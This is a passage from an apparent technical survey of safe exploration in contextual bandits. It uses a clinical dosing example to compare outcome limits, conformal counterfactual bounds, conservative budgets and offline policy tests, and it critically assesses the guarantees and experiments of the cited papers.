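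$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T \cdot P\big(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T\big).$$

The second term is the loss from abstaining in unfamiliar contexts. With many features, the first term grows almost as fast as $T$, the most a learner could lose by always abstaining. Even with one feature, and ignoring constants, the first term falls below $T$ only after about 24 million rounds. Much of this slowness comes from treating each cube separately. Liaw and Plaut suggest sharing results between neighbouring cubes and extending the trusted region around cubes that prove beneficial, much as SafeOpt extends its safe set.

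## Limiting actual outcomes instead of averages

Suppose the clinic counts any score below 0.3 as a severe reaction and compares two drugs. Every patient on drug A scores close to 0.6. On drug B, four patients in five score 0.7 and the fifth scores 0.2, so the average is also 0.6. Both drugs have a gap of 0.1, so with enough data both pass the safety test, even though drug B causes a severe reaction in 20% of patients. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the clinic more certain of the average.

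To rule out drug B, the clinic has to limit outcomes directly. It could limit the chance that a patient's side effects exceed a ceiling, the chance that a patient does worse than on the standard dose, or the share of patients it makes a mistake about. Each limit needs its own test.

### A buffer for the spread of outcomes

Dragazis and Pacchiano study a drug whose dose raises both the average cost and its variability. Let $u$ be the strength of the dose on a known dose-response curve, from 0 for no dose to 1 for the full dose. The cost that a patient with context $x$ actually experiences is

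$$C = u\,\big(c(x) + \xi\big),$$

where $c(x)$ is the expected cost at full dose and $\xi$ is noise with the bound $R$ used earlier. Halving the strength halves both the expected cost and its spread. The rule is that $C$ may exceed a ceiling $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$.

The cost exceeds the ceiling when $\xi > \tau/u - c(x)$. The assumption about $R$ implies that the noise exceeds a positive value $v$ with probability at most $e^{-v^2/(2R^2)}$, which equals $\delta$ when $v = R\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$. A dose therefore meets the rule if

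$$u\left[c(x) + R\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right] \le \tau.$$

A limit on the average would require only $u\,c(x) \le \tau$. The extra term is the buffer for spread.

If the ceiling is 0.5, a patient has $c(x) = 0.8$, the noise has $R = 0.25$, and $\delta = 0.05$, then a limit on the average allows a strength of 0.625. The expected cost is then 0.5, so if the noise is symmetric, about half of such patients exceed the ceiling. Adding the buffer of 0.61 to $c(x)$ lowers the permitted strength to 0.354.

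This is stricter than necessary for many kinds of noise. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, only 0.7% of patients exceed the ceiling at that strength. Dragazis and Pacchiano point out that a clinic that knew the exact distribution could use its percentiles instead, which here would allow a strength of 0.41.

### A bad outcome and a wrong estimate

The clinic has to estimate $c(x)$, so its test also includes an error bar:

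$$u\left[\hat c(x) + e(x) + R\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right] \le \tau.$$

The error bar shrinks as data accumulate, but the buffer stays the same because individual patients would vary just as much even if the average were known exactly.

Dragazis and Pacchiano bound two sources of error separately. The chance that a correctly assessed dose still leads to an outcome above the ceiling is at most $\delta$, and the chance that the confidence set for the cost weights does not contain the true weights is at most $\delta'$. For any one patient, the chance of exceeding the ceiling is therefore at most $\delta + \delta'$. The first kind of error affects patients one at a time, while a wrong estimate can put a whole series of patients on doses that are too high.

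The clinic could also ask for a 95% chance that none of its 1,000 patients exceeds the ceiling. Ignoring estimation error, it would then set $\delta$ to 0.05/1,000, which would lower the permitted strength in the example from 0.354 to 0.26.

### Why no known safe dose is needed

Giving nothing is the built-in safe action, because the cost at zero strength is exactly zero and the ceiling is positive. As in the problem of Amani and colleagues, the bound on the weights also allows a small first dose. Since $c(x)$ is at most $SL$, any strength up to

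$$\frac{\tau}{SL + R\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

is safe before the clinic has any data. With $S = 1$ and $L = \sqrt2$, that is about a quarter of the full dose.

This works only because the noise shrinks to zero with the dose. If the spread were the same at every dose, the condition in the example would be $0.8u + 0.61 \le 0.5$, which fails even at a dose of zero. A clinic faces this problem when untreated illness harms its patients, so it would still need a treatment it knows to be safe.

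The same assumption probably makes learning easier than it is in practice. Dividing a patient's cost by $u$ gives $c(x) + \xi$, with the same noise at every strength, so in this model a patient on 1% of the full dose provides as much information as one on the full dose. A real measurement also has some error that does not shrink with the dose, so a very small dose would reveal very little.

### What the outcome limit costs

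The algorithm gives the largest dose that passes the test if the highest plausible reward is positive, and no dose otherwise. With high probability its regret is of order

$$\left(1 + \frac{SL}{\tau}\right) d\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The ceiling $\tau$ is in the denominator because it is the slack of the zero dose. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove a similar bound for nonlinear models using the eluder dimension.

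The bound does not depend on $\delta$ because regret is measured against the best dose that obeys the same outcome limit. Regret therefore leaves out the reward lost to the buffer. Reward in this model is proportional to $u$, so the patient in the example gets 43% less relief than under a limit on the average, no matter how much the clinic learns.

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that limits only the expected cost, at ten ceilings from 0.1 to 1. Their algorithm exceeded the ceiling in 0.02% of rounds at every setting. The other algorithm exceeded it in 24% of rounds at the lowest ceiling and 13% at the highest, probably because a high ceiling restricts the dose in fewer contexts. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely appropriate because the other algorithm has a looser limit.

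They also tested the algorithm on NASA data about ageing batteries, with electric current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. A language model turned the previous five time steps into a context of 2,048 numbers. To have true weights for comparison, the researchers fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated it as the truth. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle large contexts, but not how it performs when the linear model is wrong. The researchers leave a thorough test on clinical data to future work.

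### Doing no worse than the standard treatment

A fixed ceiling does not account for what would have happened to the patient otherwise. A clinic may care more about whether a patient does worse on the new drug than they would have on the standard one. But it can never observe both outcomes for the same patient, even in a perfect trial.

Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients recover on the standard drug and 60% on the new one. Everyone who recovers on the standard drug might also recover on the new one, in which case the new drug harms nobody. But the trial would give the same results if the 40% who don't recover on the new drug would all have recovered on the standard one.

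Jin and Egami therefore guard against the worst case. For a yes-or-no outcome, a patient is harmed only if they would fail on the new drug and recover on the standard one. A trial measures each half of that condition in a different arm, so the failure rate on the new drug and the recovery rate on the standard one are both upper bounds on the rate of harm. For each kind of patient, the method uses the tighter bound. It keeps the probability that the next person is treated and harmed to at most $\alpha$. Jin and Egami note that treating people at random with probability $\alpha$ would also satisfy this limit, so the guarantee alone does not make a policy useful.

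For outcomes on a scale, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, put an upper bound on what the patient would have scored under the standard treatment. The bound comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns the past errors of any predictor into a margin for its next prediction:

1. Take past patients who had the standard treatment, and use some of them to train a predictor of the outcome.
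2. For the others, the calibration patients, subtract the predicted outcome from the actual one.
3. Sort these errors. With 99 calibration patients and a 95% bound, take the 95th smallest.
4. Add it to the prediction for the new patient.

Suppose that the 99 patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99 errors with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the noise is not normal or the predictor is inaccurate, though a poor predictor has larger errors and therefore a higher bound. If $\epsilon$ is the chance that the bound fails, the bound is finite only with at least $1/\epsilon - 1$ calibration patients, or 99 for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

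Let $Y$ be the patient's outcome on the new treatment, $U$ the upper bound on the outcome they would have had on the standard one, and $\omega$ a shortfall that the clinic is willing to tolerate. Avery and colleagues replace the unobservable comparison with

$$q = Y - U + \omega,$$

and count a violation when $q$ is negative. If the predicted standard outcome is 0.7, the margin is 0.2 and $\omega$ is 0.1, the new treatment has to achieve at least 0.8. This is a demanding requirement for a patient who would typically have scored 0.7. In return, the clinic needs no assumption about how the two outcomes are related.

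### An error bar that widens after violations

The clinic learns $q$ only after treating the patient, so it still needs a test beforehand. Avery and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to past values of $q$ and pass an action if its predicted $q$ minus $\beta$ standard deviations is at least zero. They set $\beta$ by a method from Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, which adjusts $\beta$ according to how many violations have occurred. The system updates a running count $k$ after each round:

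$$k_{t+1} = k_t + \eta\,(v_t - \alpha_0).$$

Here $v_t$ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\alpha_0$ is a target rate somewhat below the permitted rate. The system picks $\beta$ so that a normal variable lies within $\beta$ standard deviations of its mean with probability $k$. The error bar is zero at $k = 0$ and infinite at $k = 1$, where only actions known in advance to be safe can pass.

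Avery and colleagues used a permitted rate of 10%, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.2$ for runs of about 100 rounds. If the count starts at zero, each violation adds about 0.19 and each round without one subtracts about 0.006. Five violations in quick succession raise $\beta$ to about 2.2. A sixth pushes the count above 1, and the system then plays only known safe actions for about 26 rounds.

The system can always switch to actions that cause no violations, so the count never goes far above 1. This limits the share of violations over the whole run, whatever the true safety function is. Unlike in SafeOpt, the guarantee holds even if the Gaussian process is badly wrong, though the system will then waste many rounds on the standard treatment.

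The clinic also has to allow for violations that go unnoticed because $U$ was too low. To keep the overall rate at $\alpha$, Avery and colleagues aim for a stricter rate,

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, about 0.04 is left for violations that the clinic can see. If the constraint involves four estimated outcomes, each with its own 1% error rate, only about 0.01 is left.

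Their theorem states that each round is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. However, its proof relies on the theorem of Zhang, Park and Simeone, which limits only the share of violations over the run. Individual rounds can be much riskier, especially early on, when the error bar may be close to zero.

The conformal bound also depends on who the calibration patients were. If they came from a hospital with younger patients, the clinic can weight the errors of the older calibration patients more heavily, in proportion to how much more common such patients are in the new hospital. Similar weights correct for data collected under a policy other than the standard treatment. If the mix of patients drifts over time, Avery and colleagues give recent data more weight and use the standard treatment in every other round to refresh the calibration set. These corrections work only if the weights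 are right and similar patients still respond in the same way.

### Experiments with missing outcomes

Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of a chemical reaction, which can show what outcome the standard policy would have produced. They also tested it on film ratings, aiming to recommend less popular films that users would rate about as highly as a very popular one. The film test used only five users, because each had to have rated every film that the standard policy might recommend.

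The violations the system counted stayed below the permitted 10%, and only a few of them were real. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which had no safety limit, went far above 10%. A version of the method that was given the missing outcomes came closer to the permitted rate, so the upper bound makes the method more cautious than necessary. Raising the tolerated shortfall $\omega$ made the method return to the standard policy less often and improved results on the main objective. In a separate test on synthetic data, noisier outcomes or a worse predictor made it return to the standard policy more often, but violations stayed within the limit.

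Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most medical uses. That rate counts a patient who falls just short of the bound the same as one who suffers serious harm.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe policy to set how far a new policy may depart from it at a chosen level of risk. They apply the method to question answering and biomolecular engineering, and report that exploration can be safe from the first moment of deployment.

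### Paying for the truth when a prediction is too risky

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* considers a hospital that labels each arriving patient as sick or healthy. The hospital can pay for a diagnostic test that reveals the true label, or predict without one and never find out whether it was right. The $(\alpha, \delta)$-safety criterion caps the share of wrong labels at $\alpha$ at every point in the run, not only at the end.

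The model gives each patient a risk score $r = \theta^{*\top}x$ and a probability of being sick of $1/(1+e^{-r})$. Predicting the likelier label is then wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|r|}},$$

which is 1/2 at a score of zero and falls as the score moves away from zero in either direction. A hospital that knew the true weights and the mix of patients could treat $\alpha$ as a budget of expected mistakes. Skipping a diagnostic test uses up some of the budget, so the hospital should skip the tests of the patients whose labels are most certain. That means testing everyone with $|r| \le h^*$, where $h^*$ is the smallest threshold that keeps expected mistakes within the budget.

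The algorithm, SCOUT, has to estimate this threshold. It learns the weights from diagnostic tests in even rounds and the mix of patients from the contexts in odd rounds. Leaving out a small rounding term, it then diagnoses everyone whose estimated score lies within

$$h_t = h^*\big(\hat\theta_t, \hat P_t,\; \alpha - a_t - \zeta_t - 2w_t\big) + 3w_t$$

of zero. Here $\hat P_t$ is the observed mix of patients and $h^*(\cdot)$ is the threshold that would be right if the estimates were. The term $a_t$ allows for an unlucky run of mistakes, $\zeta_t$ for an unrepresentative sample of patients, and $w_t$ for errors in the risk scores. All three shrink as data accumulate. Until then, they lower the budget for mistakes, and $3w_t$ widens the band of patients whom SCOUT diagnoses.

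With high probability, SCOUT then diagnoses every patient that a fully informed hospital with a slightly stricter limit would diagnose. When neither diagnoses a patient, both predict the same label. SCOUT therefore makes no mistake that the informed hospital avoids, and the guarantee follows.

Regret here is the expected number of extra diagnostic tests compared with a hospital that knows $h^*$. It is at most a constant plus a term of order

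$$\sqrt{\frac{dT\ln(T/\delta)}{p^*\lambda_0}},$$

where $p^*$ is the share of patients whom the informed hospital diagnoses and $\lambda_0$ measures how varied their features are. The bound requires $p^*$ to be positive, since SCOUT learns the weights only from patients it diagnoses. It also assumes that patients arrive independently from one fixed, smoothly spread population.

In simulations with two and eight features, SCOUT's share of wrong labels started far below the limit and rose towards it without exceeding it. The informed policy, which meets the limit only in expectation, often exceeded it. But these simulations used smaller constants in the error bars than the proof requires. With two features, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, SCOUT would have to diagnose at least the first 10 million patients if it used the proof's constants. The simulations therefore support the design of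 the threshold, but the formal guarantee applies only to a version of SCOUT that would save no diagnostic tests in any realistic run.

### Who each guarantee protects

| Method | The next individual | The long run | People with a particular context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragazis and Pacchiano | Chance of exceeding the ceiling at most $\delta + \delta'$ | About $\delta T$ bad outcomes or fewer expected if the estimates hold | The same limit in every context |
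| Jin and Egami | Chance of harm at most $\alpha$, averaged over who the person might be | At most $m\alpha$ people harmed on average among $m$ new ones | No separate limit |
| Avery and colleagues | No useful limit in an early round | Share of violations at most about $\alpha$ on average | No separate limit |
| *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* | No limit of $\alpha$ for a patient without a diagnostic test | Share of wrong labels at most $\alpha$ throughout, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | No separate limit |

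The overall error rate can be low even when the rate is high among the people who bear the risk. SCOUT's model keeps every risk score between −1 and 1, so even the clearest prediction is wrong 27% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the informed hospital meets its limit by diagnosing at least 63% of patients, and those it diagnoses always get the right label. Every other patient has at least a 27% chance of a wrong label.

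Conformal bounds have the same weakness. If 10% of patients have impaired kidneys, a 95% bound could hold for every patient with healthy kidneys and fail for half of the others. Likewise, if a clinic permits violations for 5% of 1,000 patients, all 50 violations could occur among the 100 patients with impaired kidneys. The clinic could calibrate the bound and count violations separately for that group, but with $\epsilon = 0.01$ it would need at least 99 calibration patients with impaired kidneys. That is feasible for a few large groups, but not for every combination of age, weight and kidney function.

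Dragazis and Pacchiano's limit applies to each context, but only if the linear model and the noise bound are correct there. It also accounts only for features the clinic records. If an unrecorded gene makes one patient in 50 react badly to every dose, the limit can hold for patients with the same recorded features as a group, even though that patient exceeds the ceiling at every visit.

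## Testing a running total or a whole policy

Most of the tests above check one action for one patient. A looser test can check the total result over all patients so far, or the average result of a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every context. Both let a system learn faster, because good results for some patients can make up for bad results for others.

### A budget that pays for exploration

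*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* requires the total expected reward to stay at or above $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's total at every point in the run. Its algorithm, Conservative Linear UCB (CLUCB), treats the difference between the two as a budget. If $r_i$ is the baseline's known expected reward in round $i$, the surplus after $t$ rounds is

$$\sum_{\text{explored rounds}} \theta^{*\top} z_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{baseline rounds}} r_i \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i.$$

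Only the first sum is unknown. In each round, CLUCB:

1. picks the action with the highest plausible reward;
2. adds that action's features to those of every action it has explored so far, which gives a single list $w$;
3. replaces the unknown sum with its lower bound, $\hat\theta^\top w - \beta\sqrt{w^\top V^{-1} w}$;
4. plays the action if the surplus is still zero or more, and otherwise plays the baseline action.

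Suppose the clinic applies this to symptom relief, where the standard dose has an expected value of 0.5, and sets $\alpha = 0.1$. Each patient on the standard dose then adds $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ to the surplus. A patient on an untested drug might get no relief at all, which would subtract 0.45. Nine patients on the standard dose therefore add enough surplus to cover one trial of the new drug. The new drug need not share any features with the standard one, so the surplus allows trials of an isolated action that a strict test would never pass.

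The budget also stops being a constraint after a while. Suppose the new drug's true relief is 0.6, the estimate is exactly right, and $\beta = 2$. After $m$ patients on the new drug, the error bar on their total relief is about $2\sqrt m$, while the drug has earned $0.6m$ against a required $0.45m$. With $n$ patients on the standard dose, the test passes if

$$0.05\,n + 0.15\,m \ge 2\sqrt m.$$

The shortfall $2\sqrt m - 0.15m$ peaks at 6.7, at about 44 patients. Covering it takes 133 patients on the standard dose, after which the clinic never has to return to that dose. Each of these patients gets 0.1 less relief than they would from the new drug, so the safety test reduces total relief by about 13, however long the run.

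The general bound has the same form. The number of baseline rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha r_l\,(\Delta_l + \alpha r_l)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $r_l$ is the baseline's lowest expected reward and $\Delta_l$ the smallest amount by which the best action beats it. (The printed theorem omits the first $\alpha r_l$ in the denominator, but its proof produces it.) In the upper bounds for stagewise tests, a small slack multiplies a loss that grows with $\sqrt T$. Here it adds only a fixed loss.

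A simulation with 100 actions and four features used the tenth-best action as the baseline. Over 1,000 runs, CLUCB stayed within the limit for the first 1,000 rounds at every value of $\alpha$. The same algorithm without the safety check often exceeded it, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

The clinic gives up protection for any particular patient, especially if it keeps a running total of its safety score instead of the reward. Each patient with healthy kidneys who gets the high dose scores 0.1 above the required level, which offsets one patient with impaired kidneys who scores 0.1 below it. If most patients have healthy kidneys, the surplus never runs out, and every patient with impaired kidneys could get the dose that breaks the clinic's rule.

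### Budgets without a linear model

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, extended the running budget to neural networks and other general models. Their algorithm C-SquareCB works with costs, and keeps the total at or below $(1+\alpha)$ times the baseline's. It draws a candidate action using the same kind of probabilities as Constrained SquareCB, which favour actions with low predicted costs. It then adds up the predicted costs of its explored rounds, the known costs of its baseline rounds, and a margin of

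$$16\sqrt{m\,\big(Q + \ln(4/\delta)\big)},$$

where $m$ is the number of explored rounds so far and $Q$ bounds the regression method's excess squared error. If the sum is within the limit, the algorithm plays the candidate.

One margin covers the whole run, so the method doesn't need an error bar for each action. But the margin is large, about $51\sqrt m$ when $Q = 5$ and $\delta = 0.02$. With a baseline cost of 0.5, an explored-action cost of 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the calculation from the clinic example now gives about 88,000 baseline rounds instead of 133. The printed condition also leaves a small gap before the first trial, when $m$ and therefore the margin are zero, and only an untrained prediction protects that round. Counting the candidate's own round in $m$ would fix this. Deb and colleagues report that their algorithms did much better than earlier conservative ones on real data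 while staying within the limit.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies systems that learn from comparisons. The system shows a user two items, such as two answers from a language model, and learns only which one the user prefers. An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, so no score exceeds 1/2. The running total of the better item's score in each pair must stay at or above $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's total.

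CLUCB's test does not carry over to this setting. Comparisons reveal differences in quality but not its overall level, so a lower bound on total quality may never tighten. The researchers construct a problem on which the unchanged test makes regret grow in proportion to $T$, even though the learner knows exactly how good the baseline is. Their own algorithm for linear models, MaxInP-BC, bounds how far the candidate pair can fall short of the best item. If the average shortfall of the pair is at most $c$, the better item's score is at least $1/2 - c/4$. Showing the pair therefore adds at least

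$$\frac12 - \frac c4 - (1-\alpha)\,s_b$$

to the budget, where $s_b$ is the baseline item's score. If the budget would become negative, the algorithm shows the baseline item instead. Pairing the baseline with itself would produce a coin flip and teach the learner nothing, so the algorithm pairs it with whichever promising item gives the most informative comparison. The pair is safe whatever the second item is, because only the better one counts. This also means that the user may see one very poor item.

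In simulations with ten features and $\alpha = 0.05$, the unconstrained version's total fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for roughly the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC's total never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times as high. These percentages are averages over 50 runs, so individual runs could have violated the requirement. The simulations also used error bars a twentieth of their theoretical size, so the formal guarantee does not cover them. A version that protects every displayed pair is left to future work.

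### Judging a policy from old records

The other looser test takes place before deployment. A clinic with records of past treatments can ask how a new policy would have done on the same patients, but the records show each patient's result only for the dose they received.

Inverse propensity weighting avoids this problem by using the old policy's probability of choosing each dose. Suppose the clinic gave patients with healthy kidneys the high dose with probability 0.2 and the standard dose otherwise, and wants to evaluate giving all of them the high dose. It divides the score of each patient who received the high dose by 0.2, counts everyone else as zero, and averages over all these patients. Each high-dose patient stands in for five, so the estimate is right on average.

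The weighted estimate is also noisy. With a true average of 0.6 and noise of 0.25, the weighted values have a standard deviation of 1.32. For the same precision, the clinic would need 28 times as many records as patients in a trial that gave everyone the high dose. A doubly robust estimate reduces the noise by starting from a predicted score for each patient. If the patient received the high dose, it adds the prediction error divided by 0.2. Otherwise, it uses the prediction alone. If the predictions are accurate, the standard deviation falls to 0.56, and the clinic needs only five times as many records, because one patient in five received the high dose.

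Neither estimate works for a dose that no one in the records received. Testing the high dose on old records therefore requires that some patients received it before any test had passed it, and assumes that the clinic has already found an acceptable way to collect such records.

### Why the same data cannot choose and test

A clinic usually compares many policies and proposes the one with the best record. Part of that record is luck, as in the earlier example of 20 borderline actions. If the clinic then tests that policy on the same patients, the luck that helped it win also helps it pass the test.

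The standard remedy is to split the records at random, using one part to choose the candidate and the other to test it. The test results then contain none of the luck that favoured the candidate, so it needs only a single planned test with an ordinary threshold. If 20% of the records are used for choosing and 80% for testing, the standard errors are 2.2 times as large for the choice as they would be with all the data, and 12% larger for the test.

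*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presented an early safety test of this general kind. Its algorithm, RobinHood, is Seldonian, meaning that the user defines unacceptable behaviour and limits the probability of returning a solution that shows it. Users can supply their own definitions of fairness. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out that RobinHood relies on black-box optimisation, which makes it hard to use on large datasets with many features.

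Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, built repeated testing into a system that is already running. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) trains a new policy on the records of the deployed one. It switches to the new policy only when the lower bound on the new policy's average reward is at least as high as the upper bound on the deployed policy's. After $t$ rounds, the error bar is

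$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{7\,b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted rewards and $b$ is the largest value one of them can take. After a switch, the system collects data on actions that the old policy rarely chose.

According to the theorem, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy at any given time with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% in the experiments. This guarantee covers only a single point in time, although SEA repeats the test in every round. The proof also uses bounds that hold for a policy fixed in advance, but SEA trains the new policy on the same records that it uses for the test. Testing on records held back from training would fix this second problem.

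SEA made no bad deployments in the experiments on text classification and search ranking. But a version of SEA without error bars also never fell below the baseline, and it generally earned at least as much as SEA itself. The experiments were therefore too easy to show whether the error bars are needed. On two of the three ranking datasets, the error bars kept SEA from ever deploying a new policy when users' clicks were almost random.

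### CSPI-MT: testing several candidates at once

A candidate policy chosen using a fifth of the data is often the wrong one, so *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) tests several. The paper studies threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score, such as a predicted benefit or a measure of risk, is above a cutoff. Its method uses doubly robust estimates of the difference between each new policy and the baseline. People whom both policies would treat the same way add nothing to that difference, so they add no noise to the estimate.

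The method splits the records 20/80. On the smaller part, it starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds cutoffs with larger estimated gains as long as all the lower bounds stay above zero. On the larger part, it tests all the chosen cutoffs, using a threshold corrected for testing several at once. Two nearby cutoffs treat almost the same people, so their estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, and testing both adds little risk of error. The method accounts for this by simulating errors with the observed correlations to calculate the correction. If several cutoffs pass, it uses all the data to pick the best.

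To measure false acceptances, Cho and colleagues simulated a treatment that slightly harms everyone, with treating no one as the baseline. Any change is then a mistake. Simply picking the cutoff with the highest estimated gain led to a mistake more than 80% of the time. CSPI-MT stayed below its permitted error rate at every level tested from 1% to 20%. (The paper gives the sample size as 2,000 in one place and 12,000 in another.)

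The researchers also compared CSPI-MT with an adapted version of High-Confidence Policy Improvement, an earlier method that tests one candidate. At a permitted error rate of 5%, CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as the adapted method on two simulated problems, and about 50% more often on data from a French trial of job-search counselling. A variant of the earlier method with guarantees for any sample size found no improvements. CSPI-MT's guarantee is exact only as the sample size approaches infinity.

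### SNPL: choosing and testing on all the data

Splitting works badly when effects are small and there are thousands of candidates. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the data for both steps and limits how much the choice can depend on noise in the data. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing results that reveal almost nothing about any one person. If changing one person's record hardly changes which policies the method selects, the selection cannot depend much on the noise.

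SNPL goes through the candidates in turn. It adds random noise to each one's lower bound, keeps those that exceed a noisy threshold, and stops when it has a set number, such as ten. It then tests the ones it kept on the same data at a stricter error rate,

$$\alpha' = (\alpha - \delta)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2} - \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the selection may depend on any one record, and $\delta$ is a small number chosen to make $\alpha'$ as large as possible. With $\gamma = 0.1$, as in the experiments, a permitted rate of 10% becomes about 8%. In return, the method has to correct for only ten policies instead of thousands.

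The main experiment used data from a technology company that wanted to send text messages to the users most likely to respond. Each of the 2,949 candidate policies counted as acceptable if it improved user retention without raising message costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 observations and guarantees that hold at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs. Methods that split the data or corrected for all 2,949 policies found one in at most 34% of runs.

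SNPL returned no unacceptable policies in this experiment. When one splitting method used large-sample guarantees with 500 observations or fewer, as many as 44% of the new policies it returned were unacceptable. This does not necessarily break the 10% limit, because the limit applies to all runs, while the 44% covers only runs that returned a new policy. But an operator who has just received a new policy would care about the 44%.

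SNPL's advantage depends on the data. On simulated data with 2,500 policies and a much stronger signal, it succeeded in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for correcting for every policy and 51% for choosing a policy on a quarter of the data. When effects are easy to detect, the noise SNPL adds does more harm than the problem it solves.

### A policy that passes while harming a minority

All these policy tests limit averages over everyone. Suppose 90% of the clinic's patients have healthy kidneys and 10% have impaired kidneys, and the new policy gives the high dose to all of them. The average expected score is

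$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58.$$

This is above the required 0.5, so with enough data the policy passes, even though it gives every patient with impaired kidneys a dose that is unsafe for them. Correct estimates and data splitting do not prevent this, because the average really is safe.

One argument for policy tests is that they need far less data than separate tests for each group. In a trial that gives everyone the high dose, 112 patients are enough to test the average with both error rates at 5%. Separate tests need 68 patients from each group, and finding 68 with impaired kidneys takes about 680 patients. With 100 equally common groups, separate tests would take 6,800 patients.

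However, those numbers are for approving a safe dose. Blocking an unsafe one takes much less data, because the default is to reject. In the 112-patient trial, about 101 patients have healthy kidneys and 11 have impaired kidneys. Separate tests at the 5% level would pass the high dose about 99% of the time for the first group and about 0.1% of the time for the second. With the same data, the clinic could therefore almost always give the high dose to patients with healthy kidneys and withhold it from the others. If the high dose had been safe for the smaller group too, that group would have waited longer for approval.

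The reply is stronger when there are many contexts and nobody knows which patients are at risk. The clinic then needs either a shared model, with all its assumptions, or an average, which would not enforce the clinic's rule. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* warns that optimising average reward can create or widen differences between demographic groups.

Policy tests can also help find a group that is being harmed. Cho and colleagues suggest testing a policy that leaves out people below some cutoff against a baseline of treating everyone. If that policy passes, the treatment harms those people on average. In the clinic, moving patients with impaired kidneys from the high dose back to the standard one would raise their expected score by 0.3, but would raise the average over all patients by only 0.03. The method also needs a score that groups the harmed patients together, and some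 patients below the cutoff may still benefit from the treatment.

The same issue arises in training language models. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, with high probability, keeps every policy tried during training within its harmlessness limits, including the slightly altered policies run only to collect feedback. The method starts from a model known to meet the limits, estimates a lower bound on each safety margin from yes-or-no judgments, and takes steps small enough that no update uses up more than half of a margin. It was tested by training an eight-parameter add-on to a three-billion-parameter language model, with other models simulating the human judgments. All the policies stayed within the limit, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A rival method reached 2.94, but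 43.5% of its policies broke the limit. Because the margins are averages over prompts, a policy can meet the limits on average and still give harmful answers to a rare kind of prompt.

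## What happens when the test's assumptions fail

With δ = 0.02, the clinic has at least a 98% chance of never passing an unsafe dose, provided several assumptions hold. The model must represent the true scores, and the clinic's bounds on the noise and the weights must be large enough. The drug and the patients must behave the same way throughout the run. The score must capture the harm the clinic wants to prevent. The error bar measures only the uncertainty that remains under these assumptions, so it doesn't show when one of them fails.

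### A wrong model

Suppose the linear model is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ for a particular patient and dose. When the confidence event holds, a pass shows that the gap according to the model is at least zero. The true gap may then be as low as $-\varepsilon$. The clinic can repair this by raising the threshold:

$$\hat g(x,a) \ge e(x,a) + \varepsilon.$$

Raising the threshold also leads to more rejections. A dose is now certain to pass only if its true gap is at least $2e + 2\varepsilon$, because the threshold is higher by $\varepsilon$ and the model may also underestimate the gap by $\varepsilon$. More data shrink $e$ but not $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the high dose would never be certain to pass for patients with healthy kidneys, for whom its true gap is 0.1.

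This repair assumes that the model was right about the patients used to fit it. If it was wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ for them too, their scores pull the weights away from the truth. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $n$ such patients can shift the prediction by up to

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{n\, z^\top V^{-1} z}.$$

In the running example with 99 patients, that is $1.41\varepsilon$ for the patient with healthy kidneys and $2.22\varepsilon$ for the one with impaired kidneys. The full corrections to the threshold are therefore $2.41\varepsilon$ and $3.22\varepsilon$. More data of the same kind would not reduce them, because $n$ grows as fast as $z^\top V^{-1} z$ shrinks.

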